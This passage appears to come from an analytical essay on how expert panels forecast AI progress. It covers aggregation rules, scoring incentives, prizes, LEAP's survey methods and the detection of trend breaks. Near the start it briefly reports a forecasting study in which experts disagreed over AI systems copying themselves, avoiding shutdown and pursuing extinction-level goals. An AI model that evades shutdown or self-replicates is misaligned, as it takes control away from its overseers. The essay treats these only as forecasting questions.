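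Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between them. Short-term forecasts don't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

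The groups still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

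The organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly, so a typical panel might converge more. The project also dealt with forecasts of catastrophe rather than jumps in a test score, but a disagreement about whether the world usually changes slowly would affect both. If the panel of ten is split on that question, a few more rounds of feedback are unlikely to resolve the disagreement, though they might lead dissenters to stop voicing it.

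### How to find two camps

The simplest test is to plot every answer on a line. For the panel of ten, the plot shows eight dots at 40, two at 95 and none between. Larger panels with more scattered answers need some arithmetic as well.

One method splits the answers into the two groups that differ most and measures the share of the total variance that lies between them. On the panel of ten, the split between 40 and 95 accounts for all the variance in the central estimates. But a high share can be misleading, because splitting an ordinary bell curve at its mean accounts for 64% of its variance even though it has only one peak, and chance gaps tend to raise the figure in a sample of ten. Organisers can check for this by simulating thousands of panels of the same size from a single bell curve and counting how often the best split accounts for at least as large a share as in the real panel.

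The choice of scale can also make a single spread of opinion look like two camps. Suppose the panel's forecasts follow one bell curve in log-odds, centred on 50%. If its standard deviation is above about 1.4, the forecasts form two peaks, one toward either end, when plotted as percentages. At a standard deviation of two, the peaks are near 2% and 98%. These panellists disagree a lot, but their views differ by degrees, and plotting the forecasts in log-odds as well as percentages will show this.

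Organisers should then compare how the clusters answered other questions. Someone who sorted the panel of ten by expected score alone would report that two people expect a jump, when only the first dissenter does.

Rationales can reveal this mistake if someone assigns each one to a category such as "expects a jump", "thinks the trend has broken" or "extends the old trend". At least two people should do this separately, without seeing the forecasts, because anyone who knows that a panelist forecast 95 will be tempted to read a jump into that panelist's reasons. LEAP's participants wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in its first three waves, so large panels would need to categorize only a sample or use software and have people check its output.

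### Telling an error from dissent

An organiser could object that most outliers are mistakes, and that procedures for preserving them will preserve nonsense. The objection has some merit, because experts do misread questions. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a study in which only seven experts gave estimates for every task, and the researchers had to remove data from two experts who had misread the question. LEAP dropped a question about the use of AI in school lessons because so many people misinterpreted it. *Determining Possible Professionals and Respective Roles and Responsibilities* points out that different readings of an item can also make a panel look polarised when it isn't.

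Even if most outliers are errors, deleting them all would be wrong. Suppose that on a panel of 300, nine people give very high scores because they misread the question, and six others do so because they expect a jump. Errors make up 60% of the outliers, yet deleting all 15 answers would remove every forecast of a jump. Using a median or a trimmed mean, as Rowe and Wright suggest for extreme values, has the same effect on the published number.

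A forecast that others find hard to believe may come from a panellist who misread the question or from one who understood it and disagrees with the rest of the panel. The facilitator can usually tell which by asking the panellist to describe, in their own words, what the world would look like if the forecast came true. This quickly exposes a panellist who wrote 95 because they thought the question was about the share of AI companies that will attempt the benchmark. The facilitator can also compare answers to related questions. If a panellist expects a score of 95 but gives only a 1% chance to a score above 90, at least one answer is probably a mistake.

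The facilitator should make these checks for everyone before showing the panel any feedback. People who misread a question can also land near 40, where nobody will think to check. If only outliers have to confirm their answers, the organisers will remove errors at the edges, leave those in the middle, and overestimate how much the panel agrees. Organisers can prevent some misreadings by testing the wording in advance, as in the polarisation example, and by holding the first round in person so that people can ask what an item means.

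Only the panellist who gave an answer should be able to correct it, and the organisers should keep the original next to the correction. A dissenter who gets a polite query about a forecast of 95 may change it to 45 just to avoid an argument. If they can't say what they misread, the facilitator should leave the 95 in the record.

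## How individual forecasts are combined

After the last round, a panel's organisers usually have to combine the forecasts into one. Suppose the panel of ten has kept its first-round answers, with eight bell curves centred on 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and two centred on 95 with a standard deviation of 2. The published forecast may show a 20% chance of a score above 90 or practically none, depending on the rule the organisers choose.

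### Combining single numbers

The simplest rules use only the central estimates. The panel's median is 40, and a minority of forecasters can hardly change it. If four of the ten expected 95, the median would still be 40. With five it would be 67.5, and with six it would be 95.

The mean of the *n* estimates is 51. Each dissenter raises it by 5.5 points, so the minority has some influence, but readers can't see where the extra 11 points came from. They might reasonably think the whole panel expects about 51, when nobody does.

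A trimmed mean drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest estimates and averages the rest. If the organisers drop one estimate from each end, they exclude one of the dissenters and publish 46.9. If they drop two from each end, they exclude both dissenters and publish 40. They also exclude two of the eight who agreed, but this doesn't affect the result because the other six gave the same answer.

### Combining whole distributions

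Three other rules combine the full distributions. The pooled distribution is a weighted average of the panellists' probabilities. If *F*ᵢ(*x*) is the chance that panellist *i* gives to a score below *x*, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, the pool is

*F*(*x*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ(*x*).

With equal weights, the pooled chance of a score above 90 is the average of the ten forecasters' chances. Eight forecasters put it at practically zero and two put it at 99%, so the pooled chance is about 20%. The pooled distribution has a peak at 40 and a smaller one at 95. LEAP pools its experts' fitted curves this way, and AI Impacts' survey team averages its respondents' curves the same way.

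The 20% is just the dissenters' share of the panel. If the organisers had recruited three people who expected 95, the pooled figure would be about 30%.

Quantile averaging works in the other direction. Instead of averaging the probabilities at each score, the organisers average the scores at each probability:

*Q*(*p*) = (*Q*₁(*p*) + *Q*₂(*p*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*p*)) / *n*,

where *Q*ᵢ(*p*) is panellist *i*'s quantile at probability *p*. This is convenient because the organisers can average the quantiles they asked for without fitting a curve to anyone's answers. A group that combined forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States adopted the method. For bell curves, the result is another bell curve whose centre and standard deviation are the averages of the individual ones. On the panel of ten, it has a centre of 51 and a standard deviation of 4.4 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2).

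*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that this width does not depend on how far apart the panellists' forecasts are. If the two dissenters had expected 60 instead of 95, the centre would have been 44 and the standard deviation would still have been 4.4. A panel that disagrees strongly can therefore publish the same narrow range as one that almost agrees.

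The logarithmic pool multiplies the panellists' probability densities (the heights of their curves) instead of adding them:

*f*(*x*) is proportional to (*f*₁(*x*) × *f*₂(*x*) × … × *f*ₙ(*x*))^(1/*n*).

A product is large only where none of its factors is tiny, so the pool gives more probability to scores that every panellist considers at least somewhat possible. For bell curves, the pooled centre is the average of the individual centres, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The dissenters' curves are narrow, so each dissenter counts 6.25 times as much as one of the eight. The pooled forecast has a single peak at 73.5, in the region that everyone on the panel had practically ruled out.

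The next table compares these rules. Its first row takes the median of the panellists' answers at each quantile.

| Rule | 25% | 50% | 75% | Chance above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median at each quantile | 37 | 40 | 43 | Practically 0 |
| Pooled distribution | 38 | 42 | 48 | 20% |
| Quantile averaging | 48 | 51 | 54 | Practically 0 |
| Logarithmic pool | 71 | 74 | 76 | About one in a million |

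Organisers who ask for the probability of an event can also use a logarithmic pool, which in that case is the geometric mean of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). In the panel of ten, eight members gave a jump a 5% probability, and the two dissenters gave 99% and 1%. The median of their answers is 5%, the mean is 14%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 8.7%.

The geometric mean of the odds gives extreme probabilities much more weight than the mean does. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters who say 1% and 10%. If the first switches to 0.1%, the mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% forces the result to 0%, whatever the others say. Adamczewski couldn't use the rule on AI Impacts' survey because too many respondents had answered 0% or 100%. When he replaced extreme answers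 with milder ones, the result depended heavily on where he set the limit.

Quantile averaging also failed on the same survey, because respondents' dates had no upper limit and a few extremely late ones dominated the average. Adamczewski chose the median, partly because it gives the same result whether one combines the probabilities or the years, though he had very low confidence that it improved on the mean. The median forecast was always more concentrated than the mean forecast. It also put less probability on early dates, when a minority of respondents expected full automation long before most of the others did.

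### What the organisers publish

Even if the organisers choose the one rule that keeps the minority's forecast, they can lose it when they summarise the result. The pool is identical to the distribution of a single expert who sees a 20% chance of a score near 95, but its quartiles are 38, 42 and 48, which don't show that upper peak. To show it, the organisers would have to publish the whole curve, the 90% quantile (which is 95) or the chance of a score above 90.

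LEAP's reports give up to three ranges for the same question. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States in 2030. The table shows the three ranges around that figure and the corresponding ranges for the panel of ten.

| Range | LEAP, share of working hours | Panel of ten, score |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles of the panellists' central estimates | 9–30% | 40–40 |
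| Median of the panellists' lower and upper quartiles | 9–28% | 37–43 |
| Quartiles of the pooled distribution | 7–35% | 38–48 |

The first range measures only disagreement between panellists, and the second roughly indicates how unsure a typical panellist is. Murphy and colleagues warn that readers can't interpret the second as an ordinary confidence interval. The third combines both. A reader couldn't learn from any of the three that two of the ten panellists expect 95.

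### Uncertainty and disagreement

The variance of a pooled distribution splits neatly into two parts:

total variance = average of the panellists' own variances + variance of their means.

The first part is the uncertainty within each person's forecast, and the second is the disagreement between people. On the panel of ten, the first part is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 4 = 20.8. The second is 0.8 × 0.2 × 55² = 484, since the two groups' means are 55 points apart. Disagreement therefore makes up 96% of the total. Quantile averaging discards the second part. The combined forecast's variance is then 19.4, slightly below the panellists' average of 20.8, and Cooke proves that it can never exceed that average.

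Disagreement among experts made up 51% of the total variance in LEAP's forecasts, but the proportion varied by question. It was 59% for the share of drug sales in 2030 that would come from drugs discovered with AI, and 47% for the share of ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars that year. On the question about working hours, it rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030, so the experts' views diverged faster than their individual uncertainty grew.

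When disagreement makes up a large share of the total variance, it does not necessarily mean that the panel has split into two camps. For example, ten panellists could have central estimates evenly spaced between about 17 and 85, with a variance of 20.8 for each person's forecast. Their mean would also be 51, and disagreement would also make up 96% of the total variance, but no gap would divide them into two groups. Their pooled forecast would give less than a 2% chance of a score above 90.

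A small share of variance from disagreement does not rule out a jump either. If all ten panellists saw an 80% chance of a score near 40 and a 20% chance of one near 95, their pooled distribution would be the same as the real panel's, but none of the variance would come from disagreement. The variance split is worth publishing alongside the pooled distribution because it distinguishes a panel in which everyone takes a jump seriously from one in which a few people are sure of it.

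Finding camps among respondents requires looking at their individual answers. Adamczewski examined those answers for AI Impacts' question about the automation of every occupation. For 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster of respondents who put the probability near zero and another who put it near one. Some of this split may come from the survey asking the question in two forms. He found no such strong split for any year on the question about every task.

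### Accuracy on ordinary questions

The pool is the best of these rules at keeping a minority's forecast, but it may not be the most accurate. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), who showed that a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated.

Averaging forecasts can produce a pooled forecast that is too cautious, even when each forecaster is well calibrated, because it doesn't add up the evidence behind them. Suppose an event has a 50% chance beforehand, and two forecasters each see a different, independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each forecaster says 80% when their clue points to the event. When both say 80%, the average is also 80%. But each clue multiplies the odds by four, so the two together raise them to 16 to 1, and the event happens 94% of the time.

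Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the combined probability away from 50%. One formula is

*p*′ = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*), with *a* greater than 1.

Extremizing with *a* = 2 turns the 80% in the example into the correct 94%. But if both forecasters had seen the same clue, 80% would already have been right, and extremizing would have made the forecast overconfident. Panels on AI could run this risk, since their members may all have extended the same trend chart.

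Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, compared 21 ways of combining probabilities on three sets of forecasts. Two sets were about world events, and the third was about whether 25 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Only the third set had the information needed for every method. An extremized mean was among the best methods on all three sets, while the plain mean was consistently among the worst.

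This result probably overstates the benefit of extremizing. The team used the known outcomes to choose how strongly to extremize, which is impossible when the outcome is still unknown. The plain mean was also on the correct side of 50% more than 84% of the time, and extremizing improves a forecast that is already on the correct side. The differences between methods were small. For the research findings, the average squared error ranged only from 0.11 to 0.15, and Hanea and colleagues don't consider any of their results conclusive.

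Extremizing suppresses a minority's forecast of a jump almost as much as taking the median does. The curve that the team used for the research findings turns 70% into 94% but 20% into 0.7%. Applying it to the ten-member panel's 20% chance of a score above 90 would remove nearly all of the dissenters' influence.

The median also did poorly in this comparison, although it slightly outperformed the mean on one of the two sets about world events. Hanea and colleagues take its poor performance as some support for the idea that outliers contain useful information. The two sets where it did worst came from groups that used the IDEA protocol, and they suggest that people who kept an unusual view after the group's discussion may have had good reasons for it. This evidence is indirect, because they didn't check how often the outliers were right.

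Some of the better methods gave more weight to people who stated narrower ranges. If the organisers of the panel of ten used a similar rule, weighting each panellist by the inverse of their standard deviation, the two dissenters would have 38% of the total weight instead of 20%. They deserve the extra weight only if their confidence is justified.

Quantile averaging may also be a poor remedy for a pool that is too cautious, because the narrower ranges it produces are often poorly calibrated. Cooke tested this on 49 studies in which 530 experts had also answered questions with known answers. He checked whether the true values fell within the combined ranges about as often as they should. At the usual 5% significance level, the quantile average failed in 28 studies and the equally weighted pool in two. In 15 studies, the quantile average failed even at the 0.1% level.

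The likely reason is that real experts aren't calibrated in the way Ranjan and Gneiting's result assumes. Only 140 of the 530 experts passed the same test individually. When experts' own ranges are too narrow, the extra width of a pool makes up for some of their overconfidence, and quantile averaging loses that benefit. The pool's median was also more accurate, typically missing the true value by 43%, compared with 63% for the average of the experts' medians. Cooke recommends quantile averaging for a different task, such as estimating a quantity at 15 km from forecasts for 10 km and 20 km.

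None of these comparisons tests sudden breaks from a trend separately, and the best rule for ordinary questions may be a poor one for jumps. Suppose the panel of ten repeats its forecast for many benchmarks, and the score is 40 if no jump happens and 95 if one does. Judged by average error in points, the median of 40 is better than the mean of 51 unless jumps happen more than half the time. Judged by squared error, which gives large misses more weight, the mean is better when jumps happen more than one time in ten. An organiser who picks a rule by its past accuracy is therefore also deciding, through the choice of error measure, how much a missed jump should count.

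### Weighting panellists by their record

The methods described so far give every panellist equal weight, except where they give more to those with narrow ranges. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from the same field. For each question, experts state 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a quantity whose true value the organisers know or will soon learn. The 49 studies each used between seven and 21 of these questions.

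*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets out how the scoring works. The three quantiles divide the scale into four intervals, and the true values should fall into them with frequencies of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If *p*ᵢ stands for these expected shares and *s*ᵢ for the shares actually observed over *N* questions, the gap between them is

*G* = 2*N* × (*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)).

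The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large by chance. An expert with five true values on each side of their median and none in the outer intervals has a gap of 2.1 and a score of 0.55.

A second score, for informativeness, measures how concentrated the forecasts are compared with a flat distribution over the whole plausible range. Doubling it roughly corresponds to halving the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers then use the weights in an ordinary pool. In practice, calibration affects the weights far more than informativeness, because the best and worst experts in a study generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more in calibration score and by much less in informativeness.

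Performance weighting had the best combined score in 40 of Cooke's 49 studies. He calculated this on the same questions used to set the weights, which gives the method an advantage. But Hanea and colleagues note that performance weighting also does better when the weights are set on some questions and tested on others, at least for forecasts of quantities. They add that measuring performance reliably takes many more test questions when experts forecast the probability of an event.

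Test questions from steady years may reward panelists who extend the trend, which is a problem when the panel is forecasting jumps. Suppose the panel of ten answers ten test questions about past benchmark scores from such years. The eight who extend the trend do well, with five true values on each side of their medians. The two dissenters expect faster progress, so three true values fall below their 5% quantiles and the other seven fall between their 5% quantiles and their medians. Now suppose three of the ten scores had jumped. The eight would have three true values above their 95% quantiles, four between their medians and 95% quantiles, and three below their medians, while the dissenters would have five on each side of their medians.

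| Test questions | Calibration of each of the eight | Calibration of each dissenter | Pool's chance of a score above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from steady years | 0.55 | 0.0007 | 0.03% |
| Three jumps in ten | 0.06 | 0.55 | 69% |

These figures assume that all panellists are equally informative and that the organisers set no cut-off. Both rows use the same forecasts for the new benchmark, so the choice of test questions alone raises the published probability from near zero to more than two in three.

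The worry is therefore justified in principle, although it doesn't apply to every dissenter. Someone who forecasts 95 because they have seen an unreleased model's scores may have forecast the trend in all the earlier cases and scored as well as the eight. The dissenters in the first row also partly deserve their low weight, because they were wrong about the steady years. The 49 studies can't show how serious the problem would be for AI, because none of them was about AI. Organisers using the method could include test questions from periods with a known break, and publish the equally weighted pool alongside the weighted one.

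### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a rule in 2017 that can select a minority's answer without test questions. The organisers ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than the group predicted.

The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes, because it is the state's best-known city, and they expect most others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the rule selects it even if "yes" has the majority.

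Suppose the panel of ten is asked whether the score will exceed 70, and only the two dissenters say yes. Each of the other eight predicts that 5% of the panel will say yes, and each dissenter predicts 10%. The average prediction is 6%, but the actual share is 20%, so the rule selects "yes" even though eight of the ten said no.

The rule assumes that more experts will see signs of a jump if one is coming. Suppose 20% of experts would see such signs before a jump and 2% would see them otherwise. No expert is certain which situation they are in, so their predictions of the "yes" share fall between 2% and 20%. If the actual share is 20%, it is above the average prediction, which suggests that a jump is coming.

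Prelec and his co-authors tested the rule on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and estimates of artwork prices. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. But all these questions already had answers, and some people could know them or had relevant training. A benchmark score two years away has no answer yet, and the dissenters may have a mistaken theory instead of better evidence. The rule will still select their forecast if the rest of the panel underestimates how many people believe that theory.

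Small panels make this worse. If only one person on the panel of ten had said yes, the actual share would have been 10%, still well above a prediction of about 6%. One panellist who misread the question could therefore reverse the panel's answer. The rule also produces a "yes" without a probability, so planners can't learn from it how likely the jump is.

The organisers would have to ask for the predictions in the first round of a Delphi, because once the panellists have seen a chart of everyone's answers, they will all predict that 20% will say yes, and no answer can be surprisingly popular. The predictions are useful even without the rule. If the eight who say no expect almost no one to disagree with them, the organisers know that the majority hasn't yet considered the dissenters' case.

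## How scoring and prizes shape what experts report

Every rule for combining forecasts assumes that the panellists reported what they believe. But they may have reasons to report something else, some of which come from the organisers. LEAP pays its experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, whatever they forecast. According to Murphy and colleagues, it also offers prizes for accuracy to encourage truthful answers.

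LEAP measures accuracy with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect the best score if they report their true beliefs. None of its rules gives experts a reason to lie about the chance of a jump, but some barely reward them for reporting that chance.

### What a score on quartiles rewards

For quantiles, LEAP uses the pinball loss, where lower is better. If *τ* is the probability level of the quantile, *q* the expert's answer and *y* the outcome, then

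loss = *τ* × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is at or above *q*,
loss = (1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*.

If the score turns out to be 45, a panellist from the group of eight who expect about 40, with quartiles of 36.6, 40 and 43.4, loses 0.25 × 8.4 = 2.1 points on the lower quartile, 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on the median and 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2 on the upper quartile, for a total of 5.8.

The formula's uneven weights encourage honesty. Raising the reported upper quartile by one point adds 0.25 to the penalty if the outcome falls below it and subtracts 0.75 if the outcome falls above it. The two effects balance on average when the outcome is three times as likely to fall below the reported value as above it, which is the definition of an upper quartile.

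The expert who sees an 80% chance of a score near 40 and a 20% chance of one near 95 can answer honestly or ignore the jump and copy the eight. The table gives the expert's expected loss from each choice.

| Answers | Three quartiles | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 19.9 | 4.6 |
| Copied from the eight | 20.3 | 9.4 |

Scoring experts only on the quartiles gives them little incentive to investigate a possible jump, because honest reporting reduces their expected loss by just 2%. Adding the 90% quantile strengthens the incentive, because honest reporting halves the expected loss at that quantile.

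Scoring only the quartiles also doesn't reward experts for knowing how far the benchmark score might jump. A colleague who sees a 20% chance of a score near 55 gives the same three quartiles as this expert, so they always lose the same number of points. If the result is 95, both lose about 77. If the 90% quantile were scored, the expert would lose nothing on it and the colleague would lose 36 points.

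Asking for the probability of a jump gives experts little incentive to report small probabilities accurately if their answers are scored with the Brier score, as they are in LEAP. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes *p* but reports *r* therefore expects a score that is worse by (*p* − *r*)². Reporting 5% instead of 20% worsens the expected score by 0.0225, while reporting 0% instead of 2% worsens it by only 0.0004. Under a logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, a panellist who reports 0% gets an infinitely bad score if the jump happens.

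### Prizes for the best few

Proper scores encourage honesty when organisers pay forecasters directly according to their scores. Witkowski (2021) notes in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that this rarely happens outside experiments. Most real contests rank the forecasters and give prizes only to those at the top, so forecasters try to beat each other rather than maximise their expected score. Murphy and colleagues, citing Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), warn that large prizes for top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts.

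Suppose all ten members of a panel privately give a jump a 20% chance, and the organisers offer one prize for the best score on that question, drawing lots to break ties. If everyone reports 20%, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. A panellist who reports 0% instead has an 80% chance of winning, because they win whenever no jump happens, so others have reason to do the same. But once most of the panel reports 0%, someone who reports 100% has few rivals for the prize if the jump happens.

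Panellists no longer have an incentive to switch once eight report 0% and two report 100%. Each of the eight then wins with probability 0.8 / 8, and each of the other two with probability 0.2 / 2, so everyone's chance of winning is back to one in ten. The panel seems to contain a confident majority and two confident dissenters, though all ten believe the probability is 20%. The mean of their reports is still 20%, but the median has fallen to 0%.

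Real panellists are unlikely to calculate this carefully, and a ranking over many questions makes the best strategy less obvious. LEAP also standardises the scores on each question. If two of ten panellists do equally well and the other eight equally badly, ordinary standardising puts the two who did well two standard deviations above the average, however large the jump was. This limits what anyone can gain from one lucky long shot. LEAP's report doesn't fully explain how its prizes work, so outsiders can't calculate how strong the remaining incentive is.

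Organisers can avoid the problem by paying everyone in proportion to their score. If they want to give a single prize, they can hold a lottery in which each person's chance of winning rises linearly with their score.

LEAP also gives prizes for rationales, which may do more to encourage minority views. In its first wave, LEAP told panellists that they were likely to win if they named an important limitation of AI that few others would mention but many would accept on reflection. A similar prize would give panellists who expect a jump a reason to write out their case. However, requiring that many others would accept the point still favours dissent that persuades people quickly.

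### Reputation

A prominent professor may care less about a prize than about looking foolish. Suppose an expert who breaks with the consensus gains *G* in standing if they turn out to be right and loses *C* if they are wrong, while an expert who stays with the consensus neither gains nor loses. An expert who gives a jump probability *p* benefits from predicting it if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *G*).

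If being wrong alone hurts an expert's reputation four times as much as being right alone helps it, only experts who are more than 80% sure of a jump will predict one. If being right alone helps four times as much as being wrong alone hurts, anyone more than 20% sure will. I expect reputation to pull established scientists toward the consensus, and commentators and company founders, who benefit from attention, away from it. When the forecast is about 2040, experts may care more about how colleagues or investors react this year than about whether the forecast turns out to be right.

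The heads of leading AI companies have publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the LEAP panel rejected such early dates, and that industry experts' forecasts differed little from those of academics and policy researchers. Twenty of the 76 industry experts worked at five of the leading companies. The gap between the company heads and the panel is only weak evidence that the heads exaggerate in public, because they may know more than their staff, or the employees who join a panel may be unusually cautious.

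Keeping names off individual forecasts should weaken the pressure in both directions. Anonymity doesn't help panellists who aren't allowed to use what they know, though. Several LEAP members skip questions on which they have inside information, so some of the best evidence of a coming jump may never reach the panel.

### Scoring without an outcome

Accuracy prizes also can't be awarded until a question resolves, and questions about AI may take decades to resolve or never do so. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) point out that organisers may be unable to wait several months for results or to ask the 100 or more short-term questions that reliable scores require. They list other ways to identify skilled forecasters, including intersubjective measures, which compare a person's forecasts with other people's answers.

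LEAP did not use such scoring for forecasts in its first three waves, but planned to explore it. Murphy and colleagues name reciprocal scoring and choice matching as candidates. They say the Forecasting Research Institute is running experiments to find a method that encourages accuracy and that forecasters can understand.

In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and others described in 2021, panellists predict the median forecast of another group, and the organisers score them by how close they come. If both groups reason carefully from the same evidence, a panellist's best guess at the other group's median is also that panellist's best guess at the truth.

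Scoring panellists by how closely they match another group's forecast fails to reward honesty when the evidence is private. Suppose a panellist has seen an unreleased model's scores and expects 95, but thinks the other group will say 40. They would expect an error of 55 points if they reported 95 and none if they reported 40, so they score best by hiding the jump.

The problem largely disappears if the comparison comes later. Where no reliable data exist, LEAP plans to ask its panel on the resolution date for a "nowcast", an estimate of the current value, and to score the old forecasts against it. If a jump has happened by then, the other panellists will probably have seen it, and the early dissenter will score better. Murphy and colleagues cite the 2021 study as finding that combined expert estimates of a similar kind were accurate in hindsight. That is encouraging for ordinary questions,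 but it is little evidence about jumps. Predicting the median and predicting the truth lead to the same answer when the panel's median is nearly right.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, is friendlier to minorities. It uses the same answers and predictions as the surprisingly popular rule, and it also favours answers that are more common than people expected. An answer earns

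ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. If the two dissenters on the panel of ten say the score will exceed 70 and the average prediction is about 6%, each of them earns ln(0.20 / 0.057) = 1.25, and each of the eight earns −0.16.

But an expert can still lose points by reporting a view based on evidence nobody else has seen. If one of LEAP's 339 experts says yes and the others predicted that 5% would, that expert scores −2.8. Saying no would have scored slightly above zero. The method relies on a large panel. It also assumes that people who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do, but someone who knows that nobody else has seen the evidence doesn't expect that.

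Choice matching, which Cvitanić and others proposed in 2019, links a question that nobody can score to one that the organisers can. They might ask whether a jump will happen by 2040 and what the benchmark score will be next year. A panellist's pay depends partly on the accuracy of their own forecast for next year and partly on the accuracy of forecasts by others who gave the same answer about 2040. Someone who expects a jump will usually think that others who expect one understand AI better, and so will want their pay tied to those people's forecasts.

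The incentive to answer honestly depends on who else expects a jump. A panellist with private evidence may think that everyone else who expects a jump has a bad theory, and so prefer to have their own pay tied to the sceptics' forecasts. If nobody else expects a jump, the panellist has no one to be matched with. If the jump is many years away, believers and sceptics may forecast next year's score equally well, in which case the panellist gains nothing by answering honestly.

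### LEAP's scenario question

LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario, but the report at first presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. Bouchard noticed the mistake, and the blogger titotal then explained that the report had mixed up three different questions.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and uses the numbers in titotal's examples. The expert's answers would be:

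| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance that progress will be rapid? | 23% |
| What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid", scored by squared error? | 37% |
| The same, scored by absolute error? | 23% |

The 36% assumes that the panel picks "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). For the last two rows, titotal imagines a panel of 57, of whom 49 will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it is slow. Squared error rewards the average, which is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 people, or 37%. Absolute error rewards the median, which is 13 people, or 23%. (The post gives 35% and 20%, which are slightly too low.)

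LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the expert should answer 37%, or about 21 people. But the expert doesn't think 21 is likely. They expect either 13 or 49 people to choose "rapid", and a single number between the two doesn't show that.

An expert with the same view of the panel would answer 23% only if they gave rapid progress practically no chance, because 13 of the 57 would choose "rapid" anyway. Readers can't tell from the published figure whether an expert reasoned this way or gave rapid progress a 23% chance and trusted the panel to be unanimous and correct.

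Probably few panellists did this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal suspects that many people simply gave the probability of rapid progress, and later results fit this suspicion. Karger and colleagues asked people directly for their own probability of each scenario. When LEAP's experts answered a version of that survey in February 2026, their median for "rapid" was 20%. That is close to the earlier average of 23%, though a median and an average are different measures, and the experts may have changed their minds in the months between the surveys.

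The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP's panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking experts to predict the panel's choice because people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, which would leave a direct question with no outcome to score. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that a stubborn panellist might call progress rapid whatever happens, and that asking about the panel separates this person's view from the group's. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's results, since several pieces of evidence support each of its five main findings.

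titotal accepted that the rest of the report stands, and that some questions need to be scoreable. But one question can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

As a remedy, titotal proposes asking for both. Experts first give their own probability of each scenario, which the organisers don't score. They then give the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, which the organisers can score in 2030. Organisers could ask a panel about a jump in the same way. A panellist who has privately seen strong results, and is free to use them, could report a 90% chance of a jump in the first answer and only a 30% chance that the panel will recognise one in the second. The organisers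 would then have a record of the panellist's belief, and the panellist could still win a prize for the second answer.

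## Repeating a panel to detect that a trend has broken

Even a panel whose members report their beliefs honestly may fail to predict a jump. But if the organisers repeat their questions every few months, the panel may help them notice a jump soon after it starts. This is easier than forecasting one, because the organisers only have to decide whether new results are too far from the earlier forecasts to be due to chance.

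A large jump should be visible in the first measurement after it happens, but a trend break takes longer to show. Suppose the doubling time of METR's time horizon falls from 196 days to 110. The horizon will be 1.65 times the value on the old trend after six months and 2.7 times after a year. A single measurement as imprecise as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't rule out the old trend until about ten months after the break.

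### Whose answers changed

When a forecast moves between two waves of a survey, the panellists may have changed their minds, or different people may have answered. If both waves have the same number of panellists, and a share *m* of them answered both times, then

change in the mean = *m* × *R* + (1 − *m*) × (*N* − *L*).

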